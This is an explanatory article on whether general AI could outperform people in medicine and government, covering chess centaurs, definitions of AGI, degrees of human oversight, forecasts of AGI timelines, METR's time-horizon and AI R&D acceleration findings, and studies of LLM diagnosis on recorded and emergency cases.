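# Could general AI outperform people in medicine and government, and who should oversee it?

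## What it means for a general AI to outperform people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, from diagnosing an illness to drafting a law. For most of AI's history, systems were narrow, meaning that each performed well at one task, such as chess, and had no use outside it. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions and carry out tasks in language, can do a much wider range of things, and several companies have said that they intend to build AGI. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI and greatly exceed the best people in nearly all cognitive fields.

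Medicine and government are hard cases for such a system because mistakes harm patients, benefit claimants and defendants, and somebody has to answer for them. People who expect AI to take over much of this work often point to chess, where machines passed people long ago. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* made this comparison in August 2026. Chess is a useful place to start, but commentators give imprecise dates for its milestones, and the game differs from both fields in important ways.

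### Chess computers and their human partners

In 1968 Mac Hack VI, a chess program written by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a rating of 1529, close to that of the average American tournament player. Computers took almost thirty more years to beat the best player. IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996, and an updated version beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. Kasparov complained that IBM had denied him the machine's recent games while its team could study hundreds of his. IBM refused a rematch and dismantled the computer.

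Three matches between leading chess players and programs in 2002 and 2003 ended in ties. The last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions came on 21 November 2005, when the former world champion Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz. A year later Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 without losing a game, and nobody has staged a major match on even terms since. People could still win with a head start, as the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon did in 2020 when he beat the program Komodo 5–1 in games that Komodo began without one of its knights.

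Meanwhile, Kasparov had proposed that people and programs play on the same side. In 1998, he and Veselin Topalov each used a computer during a match in León, Spain, which they drew 3–3. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes this "advanced chess", in which a single player uses programs to extend his own analysis, from the later "freestyle" chess, in which a team may combine several programs and people. Players call any such partnership a centaur.

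Centaurs, or teams of people and computers, became famous through freestyle chess. In June 2005 two amateurs from New Hampshire, rated 1685 and 1398, won an online tournament with the help of three computers. ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) that they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong partner 2½–1½ in the final and finished ahead of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine. The series continued with seven more tournaments up to 2008. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, centaurs consistently took first place, although programs on their own were already stronger than any person. "Consistently" may be a little strong, because lists of the winners show Hydra's name beside the second champion's, but centaurs clearly did better than programs alone.

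Their lead then shrank. Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs led programs playing alone 53½ to 42½ after 18 of the 29 rounds of a tournament he directed, with 59 of the 96 games drawn. The centaurs had scored 20 of their 24 wins with the white pieces, which move first. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing from it.

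Medical Economics dates the end of the human-AI team's advantage in chess to 2017, by which time AI alone "had surpassed even the best human-AI chess teams". The evidence for that year is weaker than this suggests, and shows what was effectively a tie. A program called Zor won a large freestyle tournament in 2017, and the best centaur (a human-computer team) came third. But a participant, Ozymandias, posted a corrected tally in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* that had Zor on 11½ points after 20 rounds and the leading centaurs on 11, with most games drawn. Afterwards, in *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still held that a centaur plays better than a program, by a margin too small to matter. Another participant observed that with so many draws, a slip of the mouse or a lost connection could decide the standings. Sources are also imprecise about the date in the other direction. In *Can Chess Survive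 Artificial Intelligence?*, Wilkenfeld (2019) still wrote in the present tense that human-computer teams are better than any computer playing alone.

The date also depends on how long the players have to think. In correspondence chess they can take days over a move and use any program they like. Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that as late as 2017 he was beating strong opponents with prepared moves whose value the programs of the day could not detect. Strong tournaments now regularly finish without a single decisive game, and he took the world title with two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. He attributes the change to programs that use neural networks, which became dominant in the two years or so before he wrote. So the human partner stopped making a visible difference around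 2017 in games of a few hours and in the early 2020s in games of many months. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), a program now even chooses which program to trust in a given position, which used to be the human partner's job.

Shoresh and Loewenstein built artificial centaurs, teams of chess programs, to study why a weaker partner would stop helping rather than help a little less. One partner, Maia, had learned from human games to play like a strong amateur, and the other, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. When they disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, picked one of their two suggestions. With a win worth 1 and a draw ½, Maia alone averaged 0.40 against a fixed opponent, and a Leela of similar strength averaged 0.35. The pair averaged 0.50 when the manager was itself a powerful chess program, and 0.54 when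 the manager had learned only which partner's move to pick in each kind of position.

The researchers then used increasingly strong versions of Leela. The gain from teamwork shrank and, in the more unequal pairs, disappeared. An idealised manager, which could play out both suggestions against the actual opponent before choosing, still found gains in those pairs. The weaker partner therefore had some better moves to offer, but they were few, and no realistic manager could identify them. The people in the study were simulated and lacked a real player's opening preparation and feel for the clock, so the numbers do not carry over to human teams. However, a person supervising a stronger machine faces the same difficulty, because they have to recognise the few occasions on which it is wrong, and general skill at the task is a poor guide to those.

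Nickel describes a player who failed at this in a 2014 game. Black passed over a winning queen check because several programs scored the position as a draw, and Nickel blamed the mistake on too much faith in the engines. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

### Why chess is easy to score

According to Wilkenfeld, the computer scientist Claude Shannon thought in 1950 that chess suited machines because its rules are clearly defined. Chance plays no part in the game, both sides see the whole board, and every game ends in a clear win, loss or draw. A program can also practise without limit. The AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules and let it learn by playing itself. In 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish, until then the strongest program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Matches can also be repeated to check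 a result, and in a thousand-game rematch AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

Medicine resembles a board game in some ways. It has rules, such as a drug's maximum dose, and an AI can practise on written cases as often as its makers like. But a doctor treating a real patient has incomplete information, the illness changes during treatment, and the result may take years to appear. Nobody can go back and give the patient the other drug to see what would have happened, so researchers have to compare groups of patients, ideally assigned at random. Even the goal can be unclear, since one patient wants every extra month of life and another would give up several to avoid the side effects.

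Government is even less like chess. An official who checks whether a claimant's income falls below a legal limit is working with fixed rules and a right answer. The minister who sets the limit has neither, because citizens disagree about what a good result would be and change their behaviour once the rule changes. No country can run the policy a thousand times to test it. Excelling at the official's task would therefore be little evidence that a program could do the minister's.

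### What counts as AGI

METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that tests AI systems, sets out several differing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind uses a scale of five levels, from "Emerging", equal to an unskilled person in non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. METR uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all desk work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last months. Others set an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or growth of 10% in the world economy.

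The same system can therefore meet one definition and fail another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT ranked as "Emerging AGI" on the DeepMind scale because they had some ability in many fields but were below the median skilled person in most of them. They fell far short of OpenAI's definition because they did not outperform people at most paid work and did little of it on their own. If a system had all the skill that METR's definition requires but hardly any firm had bought it, it would meet METR's definition and neither of the economic ones. Whether it met OpenAI's would depend on how much of "economically valuable work" is physical. A narrow system that only placed advertisements could reach the profit threshold if it sold well enough.

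None of these definitions includes a right to decide anything. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year is about ability or money, and its meaning depends on the definition used.

### Better than whom, and at what

The phrase "outperforms humans" leaves two things unspecified. The first is the comparator, the person or group the AI is compared with. Chess computers surpassed the average tournament player around 1968, the world champion in a match in 1997, and strong players using computers of their own no earlier than about 2017. The easiest and hardest of these comparisons are half a century apart, even though chess is a single game with a single rating scale.

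Results in medical studies also depend on whom the AI is compared with, though this is often less obvious. Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, but notes that the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Hospital doctors look things up and ask each other, and a specialist team would be harder to outperform than any one of its members. The fair comparison depends on what the AI would replace. In a district with no specialist, the alternative may be a nurse with a handbook or no care at all, and an AI that falls short of the best experts could still improve on that. Similarly, a ministry with its own lawyers and economists would be harder to outperform than one overworked clerk.

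A claim that AI outperforms people must also specify the measure. Even in chess, measures of how well someone played, rather than who won, can disagree. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study, compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by programs playing alone, using the program Stockfish 4 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but did slightly worse than the programs on two measures of average error size.

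Those are all process measures, which record how somebody did the work. In medicine they include whether the diagnosis was right and whether the notes were complete. An outcome measure records what happened to the people affected, such as whether the patient recovered or died. A correct diagnosis does not improve the outcome if the pharmacy has no stock or the treatment would have been the same anyway. Some measures fall in between. Medical Economics mentions a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI and reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. This is a large difference in real patients, but it measures a step towards avoiding the harms of diabetes, not the harms themselves. In a benefits office, the speed and accuracy of decisions are process measures, while an outcome measure would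 record whether eligible families could pay the rent.

Evidence that an AI scores better than people on a test does not yet show that patients or citizens fare better under it, and better outcomes would not by themselves give it authority over them. A law student who would outscore a sitting judge in an examination has no power to sentence anyone, and would not gain it by predicting reoffending more accurately, because the judge's power comes from an appointment under law. Political philosophers call this right to make binding decisions for others legitimacy, and they dispute how far it depends on skill. In medicine, the right to treat a patient comes partly from the patient's consent.

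### Degrees of human oversight

Several arrangements lie between a machine that advises and one that acts alone, and they differ in what a person must do before a decision takes effect.

| Arrangement | Example in medicine | Example in government |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop: a person must approve each decision before it takes effect | An AI drafts a prescription, and the pharmacy fills it only after a doctor signs | An AI recommends refusing a benefit claim, and the refusal goes out only after an official approves it |
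| Human on the loop: a person monitors the AI and can intervene, but does not approve each decision | Software adjusts a patient's insulin through the day while a nurse watches the readings and can stop it | Software sets a city's traffic signals while engineers in a control room can override it |
| Autonomous AI without a monitor: decisions take effect with nobody approving or watching them | A program reads a photograph of the eye and refers the patient or sends them home | A camera system identifies a speeding car and issues the fine |

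Strictly speaking, AI is autonomous whenever its decisions take effect without a person approving each one, so the middle row also describes autonomous AI, though it is supervised. Freestyle chess offered players the arrangements in the first and last rows. In Nickel's tournament, they chose each round whether to enter every move by hand or let a program play by itself.

The labels describe formal powers. They do not indicate whether the doctor who signs the draft has read it, or how much time the official has for each file. A right of appeal does not put a person in the loop either. A driver who contests a speeding fine may well get a hearing before a person, but only after the machine's decision has taken effect.

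## Forecasts of when AI will match people across occupations

Published forecasts of when AI will match people across occupations range from 2027 to the end of this century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving. Much of the remaining difference is because forecasters answer different questions. Two questions in the same survey have produced dates more than fifty years apart.

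### The main forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers the panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents its latest results, came out in September 2026 but is based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such conferences.

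The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Its members extrapolate trends and then adjust the results using their judgement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives their latest forecast, dated 10 November. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts, which anyone can submit.

| Forecaster and date of the answers | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
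|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2042 |
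| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Make it possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Do AI research so well that a company would rather keep the AI than a team of the best human researchers working without it | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
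| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a harder set that includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |

None of these forecasts is specifically about medicine or government. The institute's definition would cover the work of an official who assesses benefit claims, but not most of what a surgeon or a ward nurse does. Forecasts for single occupations are rarer. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform surgeons by 2053. A more recent prediction is that autonomous medical AI will arrive by 2030.

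### What a median year means

The institute's median forecast of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, though people often quote it as the year in which experts expect AGI. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Under the same condition, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, or about 20% and 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

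These products are approximate because 80% and 2050 are medians over the panel and may come from different people. Suppose one member of a three-person panel gives AGI a 60% chance of coming before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of coming by 2050. The second member answers 80% and 20%, and the third answers 95% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 54%, 16% and about 48%, so the true median is about 48%. Multiplying the medians works well if the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest, and less well the more their answers differ from that pattern.

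A median also doesn't show how widely people disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the answer is a forecast of expert opinion. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already objected to how it presented an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised the text. A footnote to the 2026 results also describes AGI differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

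AI Impacts' two dates are harder to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Yet the researchers put the second milestone 56 years after the first. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. Slow adoption should not explain it, because AI Impacts defines both milestones by what machines could do. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of software, while "every occupation" makes them think of hands-on jobs such as plumbing and midwifery.

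Producing a single year also takes a good deal of processing. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. The 2042 forecast is therefore not much more precise than a forecast of the early 2040s, and it applies only to people who think about the question in terms of tasks.

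### The argument for early dates

The best-known evidence for early dates is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however fast the model works.

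Horizons have grown exponentially. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated in April that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. At four months per doubling, a three-hour horizon would grow to a 40-hour working week in about 15 months and to a 2,000-hour working year in just over three years. At the group's previous estimate of five and a half months, reaching a working year would take more than four years.

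Kokotajlo used this trend to forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the faster trend and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That impression led him to cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly in August.

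The larger change came in November, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studying whether AI was speeding up its own development. If it was, simple extrapolation would underestimate the pace of progress. Their main measure was a capability index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

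Four-fifths of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7, so on these figures AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Working from the new figures, they extrapolated the pace in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for an AI that could replace human AI researchers.

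The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since several rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), critics also question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it relies on.

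Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right, the pace of progress still less than doubled. People may overestimate their own gains, but research also requires computing power and time to run experiments, and writing code faster doesn't increase either.

Other observers accept the direction of the argument but doubt the date. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Those answers predate METR's visit to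 Anthropic, but this threefold acceleration would still be well beyond METR's central estimate.

Forecasts also seem to vary with where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff know more about unreleased models, but they also have money and careers tied to the companies.

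### Why the success rate matters

A 50% time horizon is a reasonable way to compare models, but a system that fails half the time is too unreliable to prescribe drugs, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon on the same tasks was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of at least five.

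Even an 80% success rate is far too low for much of medicine. METR fits a logistic curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of task length. If the curve through Mythos Preview's two figures held at higher success rates, its 99% horizon would be only about four minutes. This estimate is rough, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and its tasks cannot measure such a high success rate precisely. Still, the headline figure of 16 hours is a poor guide to how long a task people could safely give the model.

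Errors also add up over a sequence of decisions. A system that gets each of ten independent steps right 80% of the time completes all ten without an error only 11% of the time. In programming, a failed test often reveals the mistake and the system can try again, but a wrong dose of medicine may go unnoticed until it harms the patient.

The time horizon also counts all failures equally. A program fails the task whether it stops to ask for help or confidently gives the wrong answer. In a hospital, a request for help may be a nuisance, but a wrong answer may kill a patient, so the hospital would need to know how a system fails as well as how often.

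### GDPval and work across occupations

Software is a small part of the economy. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers more of it, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, including health care and government. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A task might be to write a nursing care plan or a compliance report. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

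In OpenAI's first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders judged as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, in December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4, in March 2026. These percentages count ties as successes, so a score above 50% does not mean that the model's work was better than the expert's in most comparisons.

The test also leaves out much of what the jobs involve. The AI receives a clear request with the necessary files and hands in one finished product. It does not have to find out what a confused patient means, notice that a file is missing or revise a report after a manager objects. The 44 occupations do not include doctors or judges, and the test has no physical work. Graders judge a care plan only on paper, so the scores measure process rather than patient outcomes.

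### The argument for late dates

AI's unreliability and the physical work that some occupations require are both reasons to expect a slower transition. The physical work also helps explain why a forecast for "non-physical" occupations can be decades earlier than one for all occupations. For example, a system could write perfect discharge letters years before any machine could turn a patient in bed.

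Adoption may also take much longer than invention. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. He notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming useful for them. Regulation could lengthen the delay, especially in medicine and government, which are more regulated than most fields.

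Alexander thinks technical problems might also stall AI progress. AI may need a kind of lasting memory that current workarounds cannot supply, or it may run short of computing power around 2028. It may also be harder to improve at the top of the range of human ability, where there are fewer examples to learn from.

The strongest objection to extrapolating from software, though, is that feedback in other work is often slower and less clear. A programmer can run the code and see at once whether it works, and so can an AI in training. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence at Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even AI research has ambiguous goals and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new method has helped. Results in medicine and government can be slower still and harder to check, as the comparison with chess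 showed. AI could still become good at such work by learning from people or applying skills learned elsewhere, but rapid progress in programming is weak evidence of how soon that will happen.

Workers' own expectations vary widely. In *The AI expectations gap*, a study published by Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the company's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff see newer models, but many of them also do the kind of work that AI currently does best, so both groups could be roughly right about their own jobs.

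### How earlier forecasts fared

Long-range forecasts have mostly moved earlier. When Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, the median estimate was a 50% chance that AI could do most human professions by 2040–2050. AI Impacts' date for AI that can do every task was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2047 in its 2023 survey and 2042 in its latest. No one can check these forecasts yet, but AI Impacts' date has moved 19 years in eight years, so it should carry a wide margin of error.

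Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts about occupations, and most have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 did so shortly after the survey closed. Experts also expected AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete 80% of the time, to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had almost reached that by May.

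In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most people's. By September it had scored 94%. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey had expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a result in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate it formally. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that only company leaders were generally too optimistic.

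The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later raised that estimate to 75%. They were grading their own work, but Todd also counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

Predictions about jobs and the economy have a different record. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people in the industry were right about AI's abilities and asks why so little has changed outside the industry. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct, but the website picks the loudest claims, so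 its tally doesn't measure forecasters in general. One well-known miss came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and reading scans is only part of their work.

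## Diagnosis tests on recorded cases

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested medical computer programs on the records of patients whose illness is already known. They give the program and some doctors the same case notes without the answer, and graders mark the diagnoses. Such tests are cheap, harm nobody, and can be repeated whenever a new model comes out. They measure only the process of diagnosis, not its effect on the patient, because treatment is over before the test begins.

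LLMs now outscore doctors on most of these tests. How much that means depends on how the researchers chose the cases, what the notes left out, whether the model had seen the answers in training, and which doctors it was compared with. Two 2026 papers in the journal *Science* provide the most detailed evidence, though they are stronger on some of these points than others.

### OpenAI's o1 on written cases

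*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, which newer models had replaced by the time the paper came out in April. The first experiment used 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The journal picks real patients whose illness was hard to identify, and an expert reasons through each case before the answer appears.

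The model gave a differential diagnosis, a list of illnesses that could explain the findings. The right illness was on its list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. If near misses and suggestions that would have helped are also counted, it succeeded in 97.9%. All three numbers describe the same answers, so a claim about the model's "accuracy" means little without the marking rule. On 101 of the cases, the model did better than doctors whose answers an earlier study had collected, both on its first guess and on its first ten.

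Because the journal publishes these cases, the model may have read some of them, including the answers, during training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing cases from before and after the model's training data ended. The model listed the right illness in 87 of 109 older cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 newer ones (73.5%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few newer cases, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −10 to 23 percentage points. The model could clearly solve cases it had never seen, but the check does not rule out a sizeable boost from memory on the older ones.

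In the second experiment, doctors and the model worked through 20 virtual patients from a teaching course, and graders scored how well they wrote up their reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, got full marks on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still in training, on 16 of 72. The researchers also counted how many of the dangerous illnesses that a doctor must not miss were listed as possible diagnoses, which matters much more to a patient with a heart attack than a well-written note. The model had no significant lead over either group on that count.

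The model's largest lead was in management, which means deciding what to do next for a patient. Its median score was 89% on five written cases that 25 experts had helped to develop and grade. In an earlier study, doctors using ordinary reference sources had a median of 34%, and those who also had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did little better. The model's estimated lead over the doctors without GPT-4 was 48.4 points (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5).

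That interval is narrow partly because 46 doctors made 197 attempts between them. But they were all attempts at the same five cases, and another five might have produced quite a different gap. Marking against a list of expected points also tends to favour long, thorough answers, which an LLM writes in seconds. A doctor who would have made the right decisions with a real patient may not have written them all down.

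Six further cases have never been released publicly, so they are the best protected against memorisation. The model's median score on them was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary sources. The model's estimated lead was about 20 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, just short of statistical significance, and six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The fifth experiment tested estimates of how likely a disease is before a test and after its result. Doctors should have some idea of both when they order a test. The researchers compared the model's estimates on five cases with those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The model did about as well as GPT-4 overall, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. On a case of suspected poor blood supply to the heart, it was much better than both GPT-4 and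 the clinicians at estimating the probability after a test.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment comes closest to hospital work. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and used their unedited records. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model correctly identified lupus in one of these patients.

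The final set had 76 cases. Two attending physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each gave up to five possible diagnoses at three points in every patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess the source, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table shows how often the lists from each physician and model included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The patient counts are calculated from the percentages.

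| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model and the physicians all improved as more information came in, and the model's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available. But with only 76 patients, the estimates are imprecise. At triage, the model scored 67.1% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 77%) and the first physician scored 55.3% (about 44% to 66%). If they had seen different groups of patients, the interval for the 11.8-point gap would run from about −4 to 27 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

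But the model and the physician saw the same patients, so the comparison is paired and can be more precise than that. Patients whom both got right, or both got wrong, don't help show which is better. Among the patients on whom they differed, the model was right about nine more than the physician was. Suppose the model alone was right about 12 patients and the physician alone about 3. The interval for the gap would be about 2 to 21 points, which is imprecise but points to a real advantage. If the split were 20 to 11, the gap would still be nine patients, but the interval would run from about −2 to 26. Brodeur and colleagues used a type of regression that can allow for repeated answers about the same patient, and found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

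These intervals account only for chance in which patients the researchers sampled, not for the choice of the two physicians. At admission, the physicians' scores differed by seven patients, while the model scored only two patients above the better physician, so adding a third physician could have changed the comparison. The marking was also somewhat uncertain, since the two markers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

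The two physicians were also specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. An emergency doctor's main job is to decide who needs treatment first and who can safely go home, often before anyone knows the exact illness. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a proof of concept. Both sides worked only from text, so neither could see how ill the patient looked or examine a scan. That probably handicapped the physicians more, because they rely on such signs every day.

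The paper had a more confident title as a December 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). *Science* published it without "superhuman" in the title.

### How Microsoft's system works through a case

In all six experiments, the model received the notes and answered. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* had objected to tests that supply every necessary fact at the start, because much of a doctor's skill is working out what to ask. When a patient complains of tiredness, for example, the doctor has to work out which blood test might explain it.

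The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), the subject of the second *Science* paper (October 2026), has to gather the facts itself. It is software that coordinates one or more LLMs to act as what Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* calls a virtual panel of physicians. Microsoft first described it in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 NEJM cases into step-by-step encounters.

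Each encounter begins with little more than the patient's initial complaint. One member of the panel keeps a ranked list of possible illnesses, and another looks for the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the others' work for mistakes. After discussing the case, they ask a question, order tests or give a final diagnosis.

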